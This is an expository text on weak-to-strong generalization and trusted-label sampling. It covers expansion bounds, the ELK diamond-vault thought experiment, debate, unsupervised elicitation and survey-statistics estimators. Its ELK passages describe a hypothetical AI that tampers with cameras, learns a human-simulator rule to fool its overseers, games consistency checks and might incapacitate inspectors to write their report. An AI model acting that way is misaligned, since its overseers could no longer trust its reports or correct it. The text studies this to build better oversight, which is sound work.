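*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) studies a teacher that labels some cases and abstains on the rest. The two groups don't overlap, which rules out importance weighting. The paper's guarantee relies instead on neighbors, such as paraphrases of a text, that connect the unlabeled group to the labeled one.

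Trusted easy labels can be treated as the work of a teacher that makes no mistakes and abstains on every hard answer. Take the answers of one true class, either right or wrong. The class satisfies (c, q)-expansion if every relevant group of hard answers that makes up a share u > q of the hard ones has neighbors that make up more than c · u of the easy ones. The relevant groups are those on which some possible student model would be consistently wrong. A student is robust on an answer if it gives the same verdict on all the answer's neighbors. The guarantee then takes three steps:

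1. Let u be the share of hard answers on which the student is robust but wrong. It gives their easy neighbors the same wrong verdict.
2. If u is above q, those neighbors make up more than c · u of the easy answers.
3. The student contradicts the trusted labels on only a share e of the easy answers, so c · u cannot exceed e.

The student's error rate on hard answers is therefore at most

(share of hard answers on which it is not robust) + max(q, e/c).

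Suppose the student is not robust on 5% of hard answers, e is 2%, c is 0.5 and q is 1%. Its error rate on hard answers is then at most 9%. If it disagrees with the weak grader on 32% of them, the grader's error rate on hard answers must be between 23% and 41%, and its error rate in the pool between about 12% and 19%. Without assumptions, the grader's error rate in the pool could be anywhere from 3% to 43%.

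The full theorem allows the teacher to make mistakes, and another version requires the student to agree with most neighbors instead of all. Lang and colleagues tested the theory on film reviews. The teacher labeled a review positive if it contained "incredible" more often than "horrible", negative if the reverse was true, and otherwise abstained. Across five training runs, a student built on a pretrained language model misclassified at most 16% of the negative reviews and 29% of the positive reviews that the teacher had left unlabeled. The calculated limits on these error rates were 37% and 33%.

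Lang and colleagues also prove that expansion can be estimated from a finite sample, but the sample needs true labels from both groups because the condition concerns the cases a model gets wrong. They had true labels for the film reviews, but a school whose trusted set contains only easy answers has none for its hard ones, so it cannot check the assumption this way. Finding the group with the weakest connection is also computationally intractable, so Lang and colleagues used a heuristic that may miss it.

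The school could still check robustness without labels for hard answers, by rephrasing those answers and comparing the student's verdicts. This would catch one of the paper's counterexamples, a student that looks only for the words "incredible" and "horrible". It copies the teacher perfectly and can only guess on reviews with neither word, but adding "incredible" to a review would change the student's verdict.

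Other failures would pass that check. Suppose 20% of the hard answers are proofs that divide by a quantity that might be zero. The most similar easy proofs divide by quantities that cannot be zero, so they are correct. The flawed proofs have no incorrect easy neighbors, so expansion fails. A student that treats similar proofs alike would be robust and agree with every trusted label, but it would accept all the flawed proofs.

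### Cases with both an easy and a hard pattern

Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, look for the connection inside individual cases. They suppose that a case can contain an easy pattern that a weak model can use, a hard pattern that only a strong model can use, or both. They call cases with both patterns "overlapping", and they call the share of the data made up of such cases the "overlap density". This meaning of overlap differs from the one defined above.

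Some examination answers, for instance, contain both a long argument and a final number. Teachers can check the number against an answer key without following the argument. A strong model trained on those labels could learn what sound arguments look like, and then grade proofs that have no final number. It can learn this only from answers that contain both. If 25 of the 500 verified answers do, the model has 25 examples from which to learn about arguments, and verifying thousands more answers that have only a final number would not add to them.

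In a simulation by Shin and colleagues, a strong student model learned from a weak model's labels. When there were very few overlapping cases, the student did poorly on the hard pattern and sometimes even on the easy one. As the share of overlapping cases grew, it improved rapidly until it nearly matched a model trained on true labels. Students also surpassed their teachers where overlap density was high in experiments with language models and with labels made by combining simple rules.

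Shin and colleagues describe a method to look for overlapping cases without true labels. The method first sets aside the cases on which the weak model has low confidence, assuming that they contain only the hard pattern. It then picks the remaining cases whose features align most closely with those of a case it set aside. A school could use this to check whether any of its easy answers resemble the hard ones. The first step would fail if the weak grader were confident on hard answers it misjudges. Close alignment also does not show that the shared features are related to correctness.

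The hard pattern must also mean the same thing in verified and unverified cases. Suppose answers with a final number are nearly always right when they cite a named theorem, because students who know the theorem also calculate well. A strong model could learn to treat such citations as evidence that an answer is right. If students who are stuck on an open-ended proof often cite a theorem that does not apply, the model would mark their proofs correct. The answers with final numbers would be plentiful, correctly labeled and closely aligned with the proofs, but only verified proofs would reveal the mistake.

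## What follows if people can verify only the easy outputs of superhuman models

A school whose teachers cannot follow a proof can look for a better mathematician. If AI models become more capable than any person, some of their outputs may be beyond every expert, and no budget would buy the missing labels. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe what could go wrong if developers then train a model on the outputs that people can still check. The argument has four premises:

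1. People can verify only some of the model's outputs.
2. On those outputs, "this is true" and "a person would judge this to be true" always give the same answer.
3. Training and correction use verified labels from those outputs only.
4. Nothing else in the procedure favors the first rule over the second.

If all four hold, success on the verified outputs does not show which rule the model has learned. This does not mean that the model has learned the wrong rule, and Christiano and colleagues say it is not obvious which one training would find. They want a method that works in the worst case, so they reject a training strategy once they can describe a possible situation, however unlikely, in which it fails.

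### The diamond in the vault

Their example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of machinery too complicated for its owners to operate. A prediction model takes the camera footage so far and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted footage, and the system carries out the actions whose footage looks best. Some actions would stop a thief, but others might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage would look just as good.

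To predict that footage correctly, the model must have taken the tampering into account, although its output does not show this. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a second output, the reporter, which uses the model's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They suppose that people train the reporter on scenes in which a weak AI runs the vault, so that people can follow everything and any tampering is obvious.

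Two different reporters would fit the training labels perfectly. The *direct translator* translates the prediction model's representation of the diamond's location into human terms. The *human simulator* predicts what a person would conclude from the actions and the footage, and gives that answer. If a thief carries off the diamond in full view, both answer "no". If the thief first hides the theft from the camera, the direct translator still answers "no", but the human simulator answers "yes".

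### Checking outputs that nobody could have produced

People can verify more than they can produce or even understand. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, which he had made with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long, far too long for anyone to read, but it is in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities (2026), in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, certified it as correct after confirming four things:

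1. The statement is the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics, and experts had examined it there.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people reported the same result.
3. The code proves exactly that statement. Two independent tools compared them.
4. The proof is valid. Several separately written programs checked it, and two of these come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false one.

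One of the independent programs took less than 28 minutes, according to Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) pointed out that nobody had understood the proof at that point.

People still had to read the statement. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* explains that no computer can confirm that the twenty-odd lines stating the release's theorems mean what mathematicians intend. Mathlib already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis, so Alpöge could not have worded it to suit his proof, but the release included its own statements of some related results. Two of those would be false if an inequality were not strict.

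The Lean case therefore weakens the first premise wherever a short, readable statement settles what counts as correct, but many important questions have no such statement. Burns and colleagues imagine a superhuman assistant that writes a million lines of code, and ask whether the code follows the user's intentions and is safe to run. A computer can check code against a formal specification, but someone has to write the specification, and nobody has a short definition of "safe" to put in it.

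Waiting also helps, because forecasts come true or fail and the vault's owners can inspect the vault. But Christiano and colleagues worry that a capable system could interfere with later evidence too, in the worst case by incapacitating the inspectors and writing their report itself. Even without interference, the owners might never detect a good enough fake diamond.

Debate is another way to extend what people can check. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a person or a weaker model decides between them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026) tested this on scientific and technological developments that few people know about. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while hearing a single advocate did not help. Since guessing would give 50%, the debates mostly undid false beliefs. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2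 improved from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that fall could be due to chance.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that debate's success on code and logic tasks depended on two conditions. The critic had to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge had to check the critic's claims instead of accepting them on trust. The second condition is still subject to the limit on what people can verify, because a judge can check only some claims.

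Decomposition breaks a hard question into parts that a person can check one by one. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) bases its guarantees on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. If neither rate exceeds 5%, a false claim gets through a check at most 10% of the time. These limits have to hold whatever came earlier in the conversation, because the model's answers can influence what the person asks next. Measuring the rates requires claims with known answers, so an evaluator might again have to measure them on easy claims and assume they hold for hard ones.

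Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that debate and decomposition work as well as anyone hopes. They still object that training a network to predict how proteins fold may take much less compute than training one that can also explain why they fold that way. If the same is true of the vault, the system could rely on knowledge that would take too much compute to turn into explanations people can check.

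### Labels that separate truth from human judgment

The second premise is false wherever people misjudge outputs they believe they have verified, and this does happen. *Averaging Bias* (2026) examined labels for whether long answers were faithful, a standard an answer should fail if even one sentence is faulty. People's overall verdicts behaved more like an average of the verdicts on each sentence, so they passed answers that were mostly correct but contained errors.

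Such mistakes in the trusted set make the problem worse, because the human simulator reproduces them and the direct translator does not. Labels from sources other than the judges have the opposite effect. Suppose teachers in the running example label 6,000 easy answers and get 60 wrong because they always overlook missing units. The school then adds 100 answers with subtle flaws that the teachers would miss, labeled by the people who planted the flaws.

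| Rule the model has learned | Conflicts with the 6,000 teacher labels | Conflicts with the 100 planted flaws | Answer with a flaw no person could find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the answer is right | 60 | 0 | Rejects it |
| What these teachers would say | 0 | 100 | Accepts it |
| What a careful, well-informed teacher would conclude | 60 | 0 | Accepts it |

Training on the teachers' labels alone favors the second rule. The planted flaws count against that rule but leave the first and third tied.

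Christiano and colleagues make the same point with the vault. They suggest having a person operate the vault, try to fool other people and then label the result. A reporter that reasons as well as possible with human concepts would also fit those labels, but it would miss an attack based on a fact about transistors that no person knows.

Some labels do not depend on anyone's judgment. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) used pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and asked which one the man wrote. People were right about 60% of the time, but the bloggers had stated their gender, so the correct answers were on record. A model trained on those answers reached 80.5% accuracy, so it had not simply learned to guess as people do. Such records exist only for facts that somebody could observe, and there may be nobody who can observe a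 hidden flaw in a superhuman model's plan.

### Using the outputs that nobody has verified

Training can also use unverified outputs, which gives a reason to doubt the third premise. Collecting people's best guesses about these outputs would not help, since the human simulator predicts exactly those guesses. Checking the reporter's answers against each other is more promising. Suppose tampering occurs in two nearly identical scenes but is obvious in only one. A reporter that mentions the tampering only where it is obvious is probably simulating a person.

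Christiano and colleagues reply that a bad reporter could learn to give answers that pass whatever consistency checks people apply. They call this reply "very far from watertight" because keeping a false story consistent across many scenes might take more computation than reporting the truth.

Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a related proposal that considers two worlds with identical footage, one where the diamond is safe and one where it has been stolen. The human simulator has to answer the same way in both, so developers could reward reporters whose answers change with what is happening. But a reporter could also earn the reward for differing answers by basing them on some irrelevant hidden detail.

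*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) varies the quality of the evaluators instead. The model learns from labels of several known quality levels, and its developers then ask it for the answer an ideal evaluator would give. The model might extrapolate to the truth, or only to what a somewhat better-informed person would say, and the training labels could be consistent with either.

### Whether truth is the easier rule to learn

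Even if the labels fit both rules equally well, training may favor the simpler one. Christiano and colleagues argue that this could favor simulating a person over direct translation. Simulation takes a whole model of human reasoning, whereas translation only has to locate a few human concepts inside the prediction model. But the size of the human model is fixed, while translation could become more complicated without limit as the prediction model grows and its concepts become less like ours. They see more hope in penalizing computation, since a translator can reuse what the prediction model has already computed.

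Burns and colleagues are more optimistic about language models. They argue that a model that can write complicated code should also represent whether the code does what the user asked, so supervision only has to elicit that knowledge.

Unsupervised elicitation takes the idea furthest by using no outside labels at all. The method of Wen and colleagues, internal coherence maximization, searches for the set of true-or-false labels with the highest value of

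α · (how well the model predicts each label from all the others) − (number of contradictions),

where α sets the balance between the two parts. Marking two different answers to one question as true counts as a contradiction. The search starts from a few random labels, often eight, and adds or revises labels one at a time, mostly keeping changes that raise the score. The model then trains on the result.

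| Task | Trained on true labels | Trained on the labels it found |
|---|---|---|
| Checking GSM8K solutions | 78.1% | 77.0% |
| TruthfulQA, questions that invite common misconceptions | 92.0% | 90.9% |
| Which blog post a man wrote | 80.5% | 79.7% |

The last two rows are evidence against the fourth premise. On TruthfulQA, the labels did not match common errors, and on the blog posts, the model did far better than people even though it saw no recorded answers.

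However, labels can score highly by following any rule that is natural for the model, whether or not that rule is truth. Wen and colleagues tested their method on an invented preference for poems that mention the sun. It did no better than guessing, because the model has no built-in association between the sun and a poem's quality. "What an educated person would say" is a natural rule for a language model, and on the first two tasks it almost always agrees with the truth.

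Canavan and colleagues tested similar methods and found that they often followed features more prominent than truth. They add that such a failure may go unnoticed. Developers would use these methods where they have no correct labels, so they might learn of the failure only when it did serious damage.

Research on what models represent as truth partly supports this worry. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) describes the notion of truth that researchers have found inside models as consistency with the majority of the training data. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models on mathematics problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When the errors were random, the 86-million-parameter model gave the correct solution 59% of the probability, whereas copying the training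 data would give it 50%. When the errors followed a consistent false rule, the figure was about 49%. A shared human misconception is more like a consistent false rule than a random error, although much larger models may behave differently.

Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, come closest to testing the fourth premise directly. They showed models example claims that were obviously true or obviously false, such as that the Renaissance began in Japan, so "is true" and "sounds true" gave the same answer. They then tested the models on common misconceptions and on surprising facts, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year.

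During pretraining, the models switched suddenly and repeatedly between the two rules, while their scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed steady. The same examples could therefore lead a model to follow either rule, depending on when during training someone tested it. Across the wider set of tests, larger models followed the deeper rule more often, but they still switched on harder tasks.

If developers had to act now, Christiano and colleagues would train many reporters with different data and penalties, and distrust a plan if any of them reported tampering. An alarm that no person would have raised is unlikely to come from a human simulator. This approach protects the vault only if at least one reporter detects the tampering, and it fails if training rewards reporters for raising alarms or for disagreeing.

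### How well present experiments represent the superhuman case

As in the tests of easy-to-hard generalization, researchers can score an experiment on hard cases only if someone has established the correct answers. Even the hardest test questions are therefore ones that people could eventually verify.

Burns and colleagues used a weak model in place of people to supervise a stronger student model. Adding a training term that encourages the student to be confident in its own predictions raised the share of the performance gap that GPT-4 typically recovered on language tasks from about half to nearly 80%. They concede that their setup differs from human supervision of superhuman models in two ways that probably make these results too favorable.

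The first is how easily a model can imitate its supervisor. GPT-4 may never have learned features that would help it copy a GPT-2-level model's mistakes, so it may avoid those mistakes easily. Future models will probably have detailed representations of how people think and err, and could imitate a human supervisor much more readily. This difference matters here because the fourth premise is about whether a model will learn to predict its supervisors, and an experiment in which the supervisor is hard to predict provides little evidence about that.

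The second is that the pretraining data already contain human-level work on the tasks. Eliciting an ability that the model has seen people exercise may be easier than eliciting one that no person has. Internal coherence maximization has the same advantage on GSM8K and TruthfulQA. The blog posts are a better test because people do the task badly, but a model could have learned the pattern from the many authors who mention their gender. Burns and colleagues add that future models may generalize differently from today's.

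Researchers also use known answers to choose their methods. Burns and colleagues compared results with the true labels many times during development, although they held out GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks. A developer who could not verify the hard outputs would have to choose a method without making that comparison on them.

Some differences may make the real problem easier than the experiments. Internal coherence maximization fell somewhat short of true labels on TruthfulQA with an 8-billion-parameter model but roughly matched them with a 70-billion-parameter one, so it might be easier to elicit the truth from more capable models. Still, most of the acknowledged differences make the experiments easier than the real problem, so failure in them should lower confidence in a method more than success should raise it.

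## Choosing which cases to verify

When experts could verify any case with enough time, the people building a trusted set can prevent most of these mismatches by choosing at random which cases the experts check, using probabilities they set in advance and record.

### Why known probabilities remove selection bias

Let πᵢ be the chance that the draw picks case i. The Horvitz-Thompson estimator, which the statisticians Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published in 1952, estimates a weak grader's error rate in a pool of N cases as

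(1/N) Σ Eᵢ / πᵢ,

where the sum runs over the verified cases and Eᵢ is 1 if the weak label is wrong. Case i adds Eᵢ/πᵢ to the sum with probability πᵢ and nothing otherwise, so on average it adds exactly Eᵢ. This is true of every case, however hard it is and whatever its true label, as long as every πᵢ is above zero and the experts verify every case the draw picks.

If a random draw in the running example picks 450 easy answers and 50 hard ones, a wrong mark counts as 13.3 on an easy answer and 80 on a hard one. These weights are proportional to the importance weights of 2/3 and 4, and they again give an estimate of 15%. But when teachers chose the hard answers themselves and skipped the tangled ones, the same weights gave 7%. A random draw of 50 hard answers would include about 25 tangled ones, and the estimate would be right on average even if nobody had recorded which answers were tangled.

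Fixing the number of answers drawn from each group also helps. If each answer is instead selected independently at random, the number of hard answers varies by chance, and the standard error rises from 2.7 to about 3.1 percentage points.

### Dividing 500 labels between easy and hard answers

Two-phase sampling first collects information that is easy to obtain about every case. It then collects information that is harder to obtain about a sample of those cases, chosen with probabilities that depend on the first-phase information. The statistician Jerzy Neyman described this design for surveys in 1938. Here, the first phase collects each case's weak label and recorded difficulty, and the second collects trusted labels for the sampled cases.

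If group g makes up a share W of the pool, has error rate p and receives n trusted labels, the variance of the estimate is the sum over groups of

W² p(1 − p) / n.

Neyman allocation minimizes this sum by making n proportional to W√(p(1 − p)), so larger and more variable groups get more labels. The products are 0.6 × 0.218 = 0.131 for easy answers and 0.4 × 0.458 = 0.183 for hard ones, so hard answers should get 58% of the labels.

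| Split of 500 labels | Easy | Hard | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the running example | 450 | 50 | 2.7 |
| In proportion to the pool | 300 | 200 | 1.5 |
| Neyman allocation | 208 | 292 | 1.4 |

The 450/50 split would need about 1,800 labels to match the precision of Neyman allocation with 500. Neyman allocation requires error rates that nobody knows in advance, but most of the improvement comes from moving to proportional sampling, which doesn't need them. A school could verify a small random sample first to get rough rates, but it would lose little by sampling proportionally instead.

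When labels differ in cost, the best n for group g is proportional to W√(p(1 − p)/c), where c is the cost of one label in that group. If a hard label costs ten times as much as an easy one, the best share of hard answers falls from 58% to 31%. The 450/50 split would then cost as much as 950 easy labels. The same money would buy about 175 easy labels and 77 hard ones, which would give a standard error of 2.3 points. The teachers' preference for easy answers therefore makes some economic sense, but it is too strong.

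The best split also depends on the quantity being estimated. For the difference between the grader's error rates on hard and easy answers, the best split is 161 easy and 339 hard, regardless of the size of each group in the pool.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, the correction from the first section, uses the weak labels to make an estimate more precise. Suppose the school wants to know what share of the 10,000 answers are right. If y is 1 for a right answer and f(x) is 1 for an answer the grader passes, the estimate is

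(1/N) Σ f(x) over the pool + (1/n) Σ (y − f(x)) over the trusted set.

Survey statisticians call the formula the difference estimator. It requires a randomly chosen trusted set but not an accurate grader, since a poor grader only makes the estimate less precise.

A poor enough grader can make prediction-powered inference (PPI) less precise than using the trusted labels alone. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) shows that when the trusted set is a small part of the pool, the grader's marks f help only if Var(f) < 2 Cov(y, f), where y is the trusted label. In the label-shift example, the variance of the marks is 0.197 and twice the covariance is 0.126, which is why the 500 labels gave a smaller standard error without the marks. A later version, PPI++, multiplies the marks by a number between 0 and 1, chosen to minimize the variance of the estimate,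 so in large samples it does no worse than the labels alone.

The trusted labels used to correct a model's predictions must be separate from those used to train it, because a model usually makes smaller errors on its training data. Song and colleagues tested this on housing prices. When they used the same 1,000 labels to help train the model and to correct its predictions, the 90% confidence intervals for three of four quantities contained the true value only about half the time. If labels are scarce, cross-fitting avoids this overlap by splitting them into, for example, five parts and predicting each part with a model trained on the other four.

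### Active statistical inference

Equal probabilities spend many labels on answers the grader almost certainly marked correctly. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, let the probability π(x) vary and divide each correction by it:

(1/N) Σ [ f(x) + (S/π(x)) (y − f(x)) ],

where the sum runs over the whole pool and S is 1 for verified cases. With equal probabilities this is prediction-powered inference, and in general it is a doubly robust estimator whose weights the analyst knows exactly. Its variance is

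(1/N) [ Var(y) + average of (y − f(x))² (1/π(x) − 1) ].

Let e(x)² be the average squared error for input x. A small increase in π(x) lowers the variance at a rate proportional to e(x)²/π(x)². For a fixed budget, the variance is lowest when that rate is equal for every case, so π(x) should be proportional to e(x). If the target is the grader's error rate and f(x) is the known error rate of each difficulty group, this rule gives Neyman allocation.

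Since nobody knows e(x) in advance, Zrnic and Candès replace it with an estimate. For numerical labels, they train a second model to predict the size of the first model's errors. For yes-or-no labels, they make π(x) proportional to the model's uncertainty, 2 × min(p, 1 − p), where p is its predicted probability of "yes". They then mix the result with equal probabilities so no case's chance of being verified falls close to zero.

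The table applies this to the running example, assuming that half the answers at each difficulty level are right and that the grader errs equally often on right and wrong answers. Without the grader's marks, 500 random labels would give a standard error of 2.2 points.

| How the draw sets the probabilities | Easy and hard answers verified, on average | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
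| Equal for all answers | 300, 200 | 1.8 |
| Proportional to the chance of a wrong mark | 100, 400 | 1.8 |
| The same, mixed half and half with equal probabilities | 200, 300 | 1.6 |
| Proportional to e(x), the best rule | 190, 310 | 1.6 |
| Six times higher for easy answers, because the grader is overconfident on hard ones | 450, 50 | 3.2 |
| The same, mixed half and half with equal probabilities | 375, 125 | 2.1 |

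For a pass-or-fail mark, e(x) is the square root of the chance that the mark is wrong. Sampling answers in proportion to the chance itself therefore favors hard answers too much and does no better than sampling uniformly, even when the grader's uncertainty estimates are perfect. Mixing the two methods fixes this and limits the damage when the grader is confidently wrong.

Without such a floor, a few cases can badly distort the estimate. Suppose the rule gives each of 100 hard answers a one-in-1,000 chance of verification. About nine times in ten, the draw picks none of them. If it picks one that the grader mismarked, that single answer moves the estimate by 10 percentage points.

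Zrnic and Candès tested the method on a survey conducted after the 2020 American presidential election. To estimate approval of Joe Biden's political messaging, the method needed about 25% fewer labels than choosing cases with equal probability and using the same model, and over 85% fewer than using labels alone. On census data about age and income, the reductions were over 60% and about 80%, respectively. But with a model trained on only ten examples, choosing cases by uncertainty could be worse than choosing at random. Retraining the model after every 100 new labels solved this. The probabilities of choosing each case may change as labels are collected, as long as each depends only on labels already collected.

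Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, choose the mixture from data. They estimate the size of the model's errors, then compute which mixture of the two rules would have the lowest variance if those estimates were wrong by up to a stated amount. On the same survey with a poorly trained model, the mixture beat both rules. The guarantee that it is never worse than equal probabilities holds in large samples and requires finding the best mixture, which is hard with few labels.

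Another approach is to learn the curve that turns the model's uncertainty about a case into the probability of labeling it. Ma and Candès (2026), in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, fit a smooth curve that minimizes the estimated variance of the analyst's estimate. They used it to compare the odds of an enlarged heart in patients over and under 40 from chest X-rays. There were fewer younger patients, and the researchers expected the model to be less accurate on them, so errors in that group could distort the comparison. With a tenth to a fifth of the cases labeled, the estimate was as precise as one made without a model from nearly three times as many randomly chosen labels.

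### Design-based supervised learning

Researchers often want more than an average, such as whether one group's posts contain hate speech more often than another's. Weak labels can make these comparisons misleading. In a simulation in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023), the labels were 90% accurate, but a regression that treated them as correct produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only 40% of the time.

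Their method, design-based supervised learning, has four steps:

1. Draw documents for expert labeling with known probabilities π, all above zero.
2. Train a model g on the expert labels, using cross-fitting, to predict the true label from the weak label and other recorded features.
3. Give every document the value g + (S/π)(y − g).
4. Run the regression on these values as if they were the true labels.

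Individually, the values look strange. Suppose 20 similar documents all have a true label of 1, the model predicts 0.7 for each, and π is 1/20. If experts label one of them, its value is 0.7 + 0.3 × 20 = 6.7, while the other 19 keep 0.7. The 20 values average 1, which is the true label.

Because the researchers know π, the model g can be arbitrarily bad without biasing the result in large samples.

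Egami and colleagues tested the method on 18 datasets. In one, a language model labeled misinformation with 77.6% accuracy, and estimating the share of misinformation from its raw labels gave an answer that was off by 9 percentage points. With 100 expert labels, the corrected estimate had almost no bias and a typical error of 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the expert labels alone. For toxic language, where the model was only 56.6% accurate, the typical error was 4.9 points with the correction and 5.0 with expert labels alone, so weak labels this poor added almost nothing but did not make the estimate worse.

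The method needs the whole collection to be available when the trusted set is drawn. If the set is drawn from this year's answers, the selection probabilities are known only for those answers, not for any that arrive next year.

### Overlap when the probabilities vary

*Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (Zou, Witten and Williamson, 2026) extends these estimators to measures such as sensitivity and AUC. The method requires each case's chance of being labeled to stay between ε and 1 − ε for some fixed ε > 0. One test measured how well a wine's density distinguishes red wines from white ones. Wines with a quality score of 6 or lower had a 20% chance of being labeled, and better wines had a 30% chance. Adding a model's predictions for the unlabeled wines cut the standard error of the sensitivity from 2.6 to 1.2 percentage points, about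 the same as labeling every wine would have given. The model was almost perfect, with an AUC of 0.996, so a typical weak grader would help much less.

Reusing a trusted set on a new population means multiplying two weights for each labeled case, one that corrects for its chance of being labeled and one that corrects for the change in population. In their hospital study, Ulichney and Coston limit both weights by assuming a minimum chance that a patient in the source hospital is labeled and a maximum for how much more common any kind of patient is in the new hospital. If those limits were 5% and four times, no labeled patient would have a weight above 4/0.05 = 80. Anyone who expects to reuse a trusted set therefore has a reason to set a higher minimum chance of labeling than the present pool requires, especially for cases that are rare now and may become common.

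### Sampling to train a corrector

Estimating an error rate and training a model to fix the errors call for different cases. A relabeling model learns from examples of wrong marks. A random sample of 500 answers should contain about 75 wrong marks, a sample of the same size chosen by Neyman allocation about 98, and a sample of 500 hard answers about 150. But the sample of hard answers cannot be used to estimate the error rate for the whole pool, or how often the model would change correct marks on easy answers to wrong ones.

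Active learning, which chooses training cases to improve a model, often picks the cases the model is least certain about. Zrnic and Candès borrow the idea but change the sampling rule because they want an estimate rather than a better model. A fixed rule such as "verify the 500 least certain answers" leaves every other answer with no chance of being verified. It also gives a corrector no confident mistakes to learn from, and those may be the most important ones to fix.

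A school that needs both an estimate and training data could reserve 300 labels for the estimate and use the other 200 on hard answers for training. With Neyman allocation, the 300 labels would give a standard error of 1.8 points, compared with 1.4 if all 500 were used for estimation. They would also provide a fair test of the corrector, since it would not have seen them in training.

### When experts decline a case

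Teachers may not finish every answer they receive in a random draw. Suppose a school draws 208 easy and 292 hard answers, and the teachers decline the roughly 146 tangled ones. If the school ignores the declined answers, its expected estimate of the error rate is 7%, with a 95% interval from about 4.4% to 9.6%. Drawing replacements until it has 292 verified hard answers would narrow the interval without improving the estimate.

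The school should record every refusal and then follow up a random subsample, as survey researchers do with people who don't return a questionnaire. It might draw 40 of the 146 declined answers and pay a stronger mathematician, or the same teachers, to spend as long as needed on them. A tangled answer then has a 7.3% chance of entering the original draw and, if drawn, a 27.4% chance of follow-up. Its overall chance of being verified is 2%, so each verified tangled answer represents 50 in the pool.

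| Answers | Verified | Wrong marks expected | Each stands for | Wrong marks in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 208 | 10.4 | 28.8 | 300 |
| Hard, verified at once | 146 | 14.6 | 13.7 | 200 |
| Hard, declined and followed up | 40 | 20 | 50 | 1,000 |

The total is 1,500, which is the true number. The standard error is about 1.9 points, compared with 1.4 if the teachers had verified everything at once. The 40 difficult labels remove an error of 8 percentage points that thousands of easier ones would not. The follow-up has to be random too, because if the mathematician picks the 40 answers that look easiest to check, the original problem returns on a smaller scale.

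Paying teachers by the hour may reduce refusals, because teachers paid per answer earn less for their time on difficult cases. Teachers also need a way to report that they could not decide. Otherwise some will guess, and a guess recorded as a trusted label is harder to find than a refusal.

### Trusted labels that get worse with difficulty

Random selection does not correct wrong labels. Egami and colleagues warn that their method depends on accurate expert labels, which even competition test sets sometimes lack. Suppose teachers label every easy answer correctly but get 10% of the hard ones wrong. If their mistakes are independent of the grader's, they will disagree with the grader on 34% of hard answers instead of 30%, and the estimate for the pool will be 16.6%. If they make only mistakes that the grader also makes, they will disagree with it on 20% of hard answers, and the estimate will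 be 11%. Neyman allocation would assign more labels to the hard answers, where the teachers' labels are least reliable.

A second teacher who labels a random sample of the hard answers without seeing the first verdict can reveal independent mistakes. Two teachers who each err independently 10% of the time would disagree on 18% of answers. However, labeling 146 hard answers twice instead of 292 once raises the standard error from 1.4 to 1.8 points. Double labeling also misses mistakes that both teachers make, though planted flaws, as in the previous section, can expose some of those.

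### Cases nobody can verify

A case that no amount of effort can label has zero chance of being verified, even if it is drawn. A random draw can still measure how common such cases are. Suppose the mathematician resolves 30 of the 40 declined answers, finds that 15 of those were wrongly marked, and cannot judge the other 10. Those 10 stand for 500 answers, so apart from sampling error, the pool's error rate lies between 12.5% and 17.5%, depending on how many of them are wrongly marked. If outputs are too hard for any expert to judge, the unresolved share could be most of the pool, and more labels on the other cases would not help, as in the audit of rotated clothing pictures.

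### Drawing and documenting a trusted set

The following steps apply to a pool that is complete before labeling begins:

1. Write down the quantity to estimate and list every case in the pool. Record the weak label and anything that might predict its errors, such as difficulty, length, topic and the weak source's confidence.
2. Verify a small random sample from each group to learn roughly how often the weak source errs and what a label costs.
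3. Set each case's probability from those figures, with a floor for cases that look safe. If the figures are too rough to trust, sample in proportion to the pool.
4. Draw the cases by computer, and save the probabilities and the random seed. Do not let anyone swap a case for an easier one.
5. Record what happened to every case drawn, including refusals, undecided cases and the time each took.
6. Follow up a random subsample of the refusals with more time or better experts, and save those probabilities as well.
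7. Have a second expert label a random part of the hard cases without seeing the first label.
8. Keep the labels used for estimation out of the training of any grader or corrector, or use cross-fitting.
9. Report the weighted estimate beside one that uses only the trusted labels, with the largest weight, the number of verified cases in each group and the share that nobody could resolve. Song and colleagues also recommend documenting what data trained the prediction model, because no statistical test can confirm afterward that its training data were separate.
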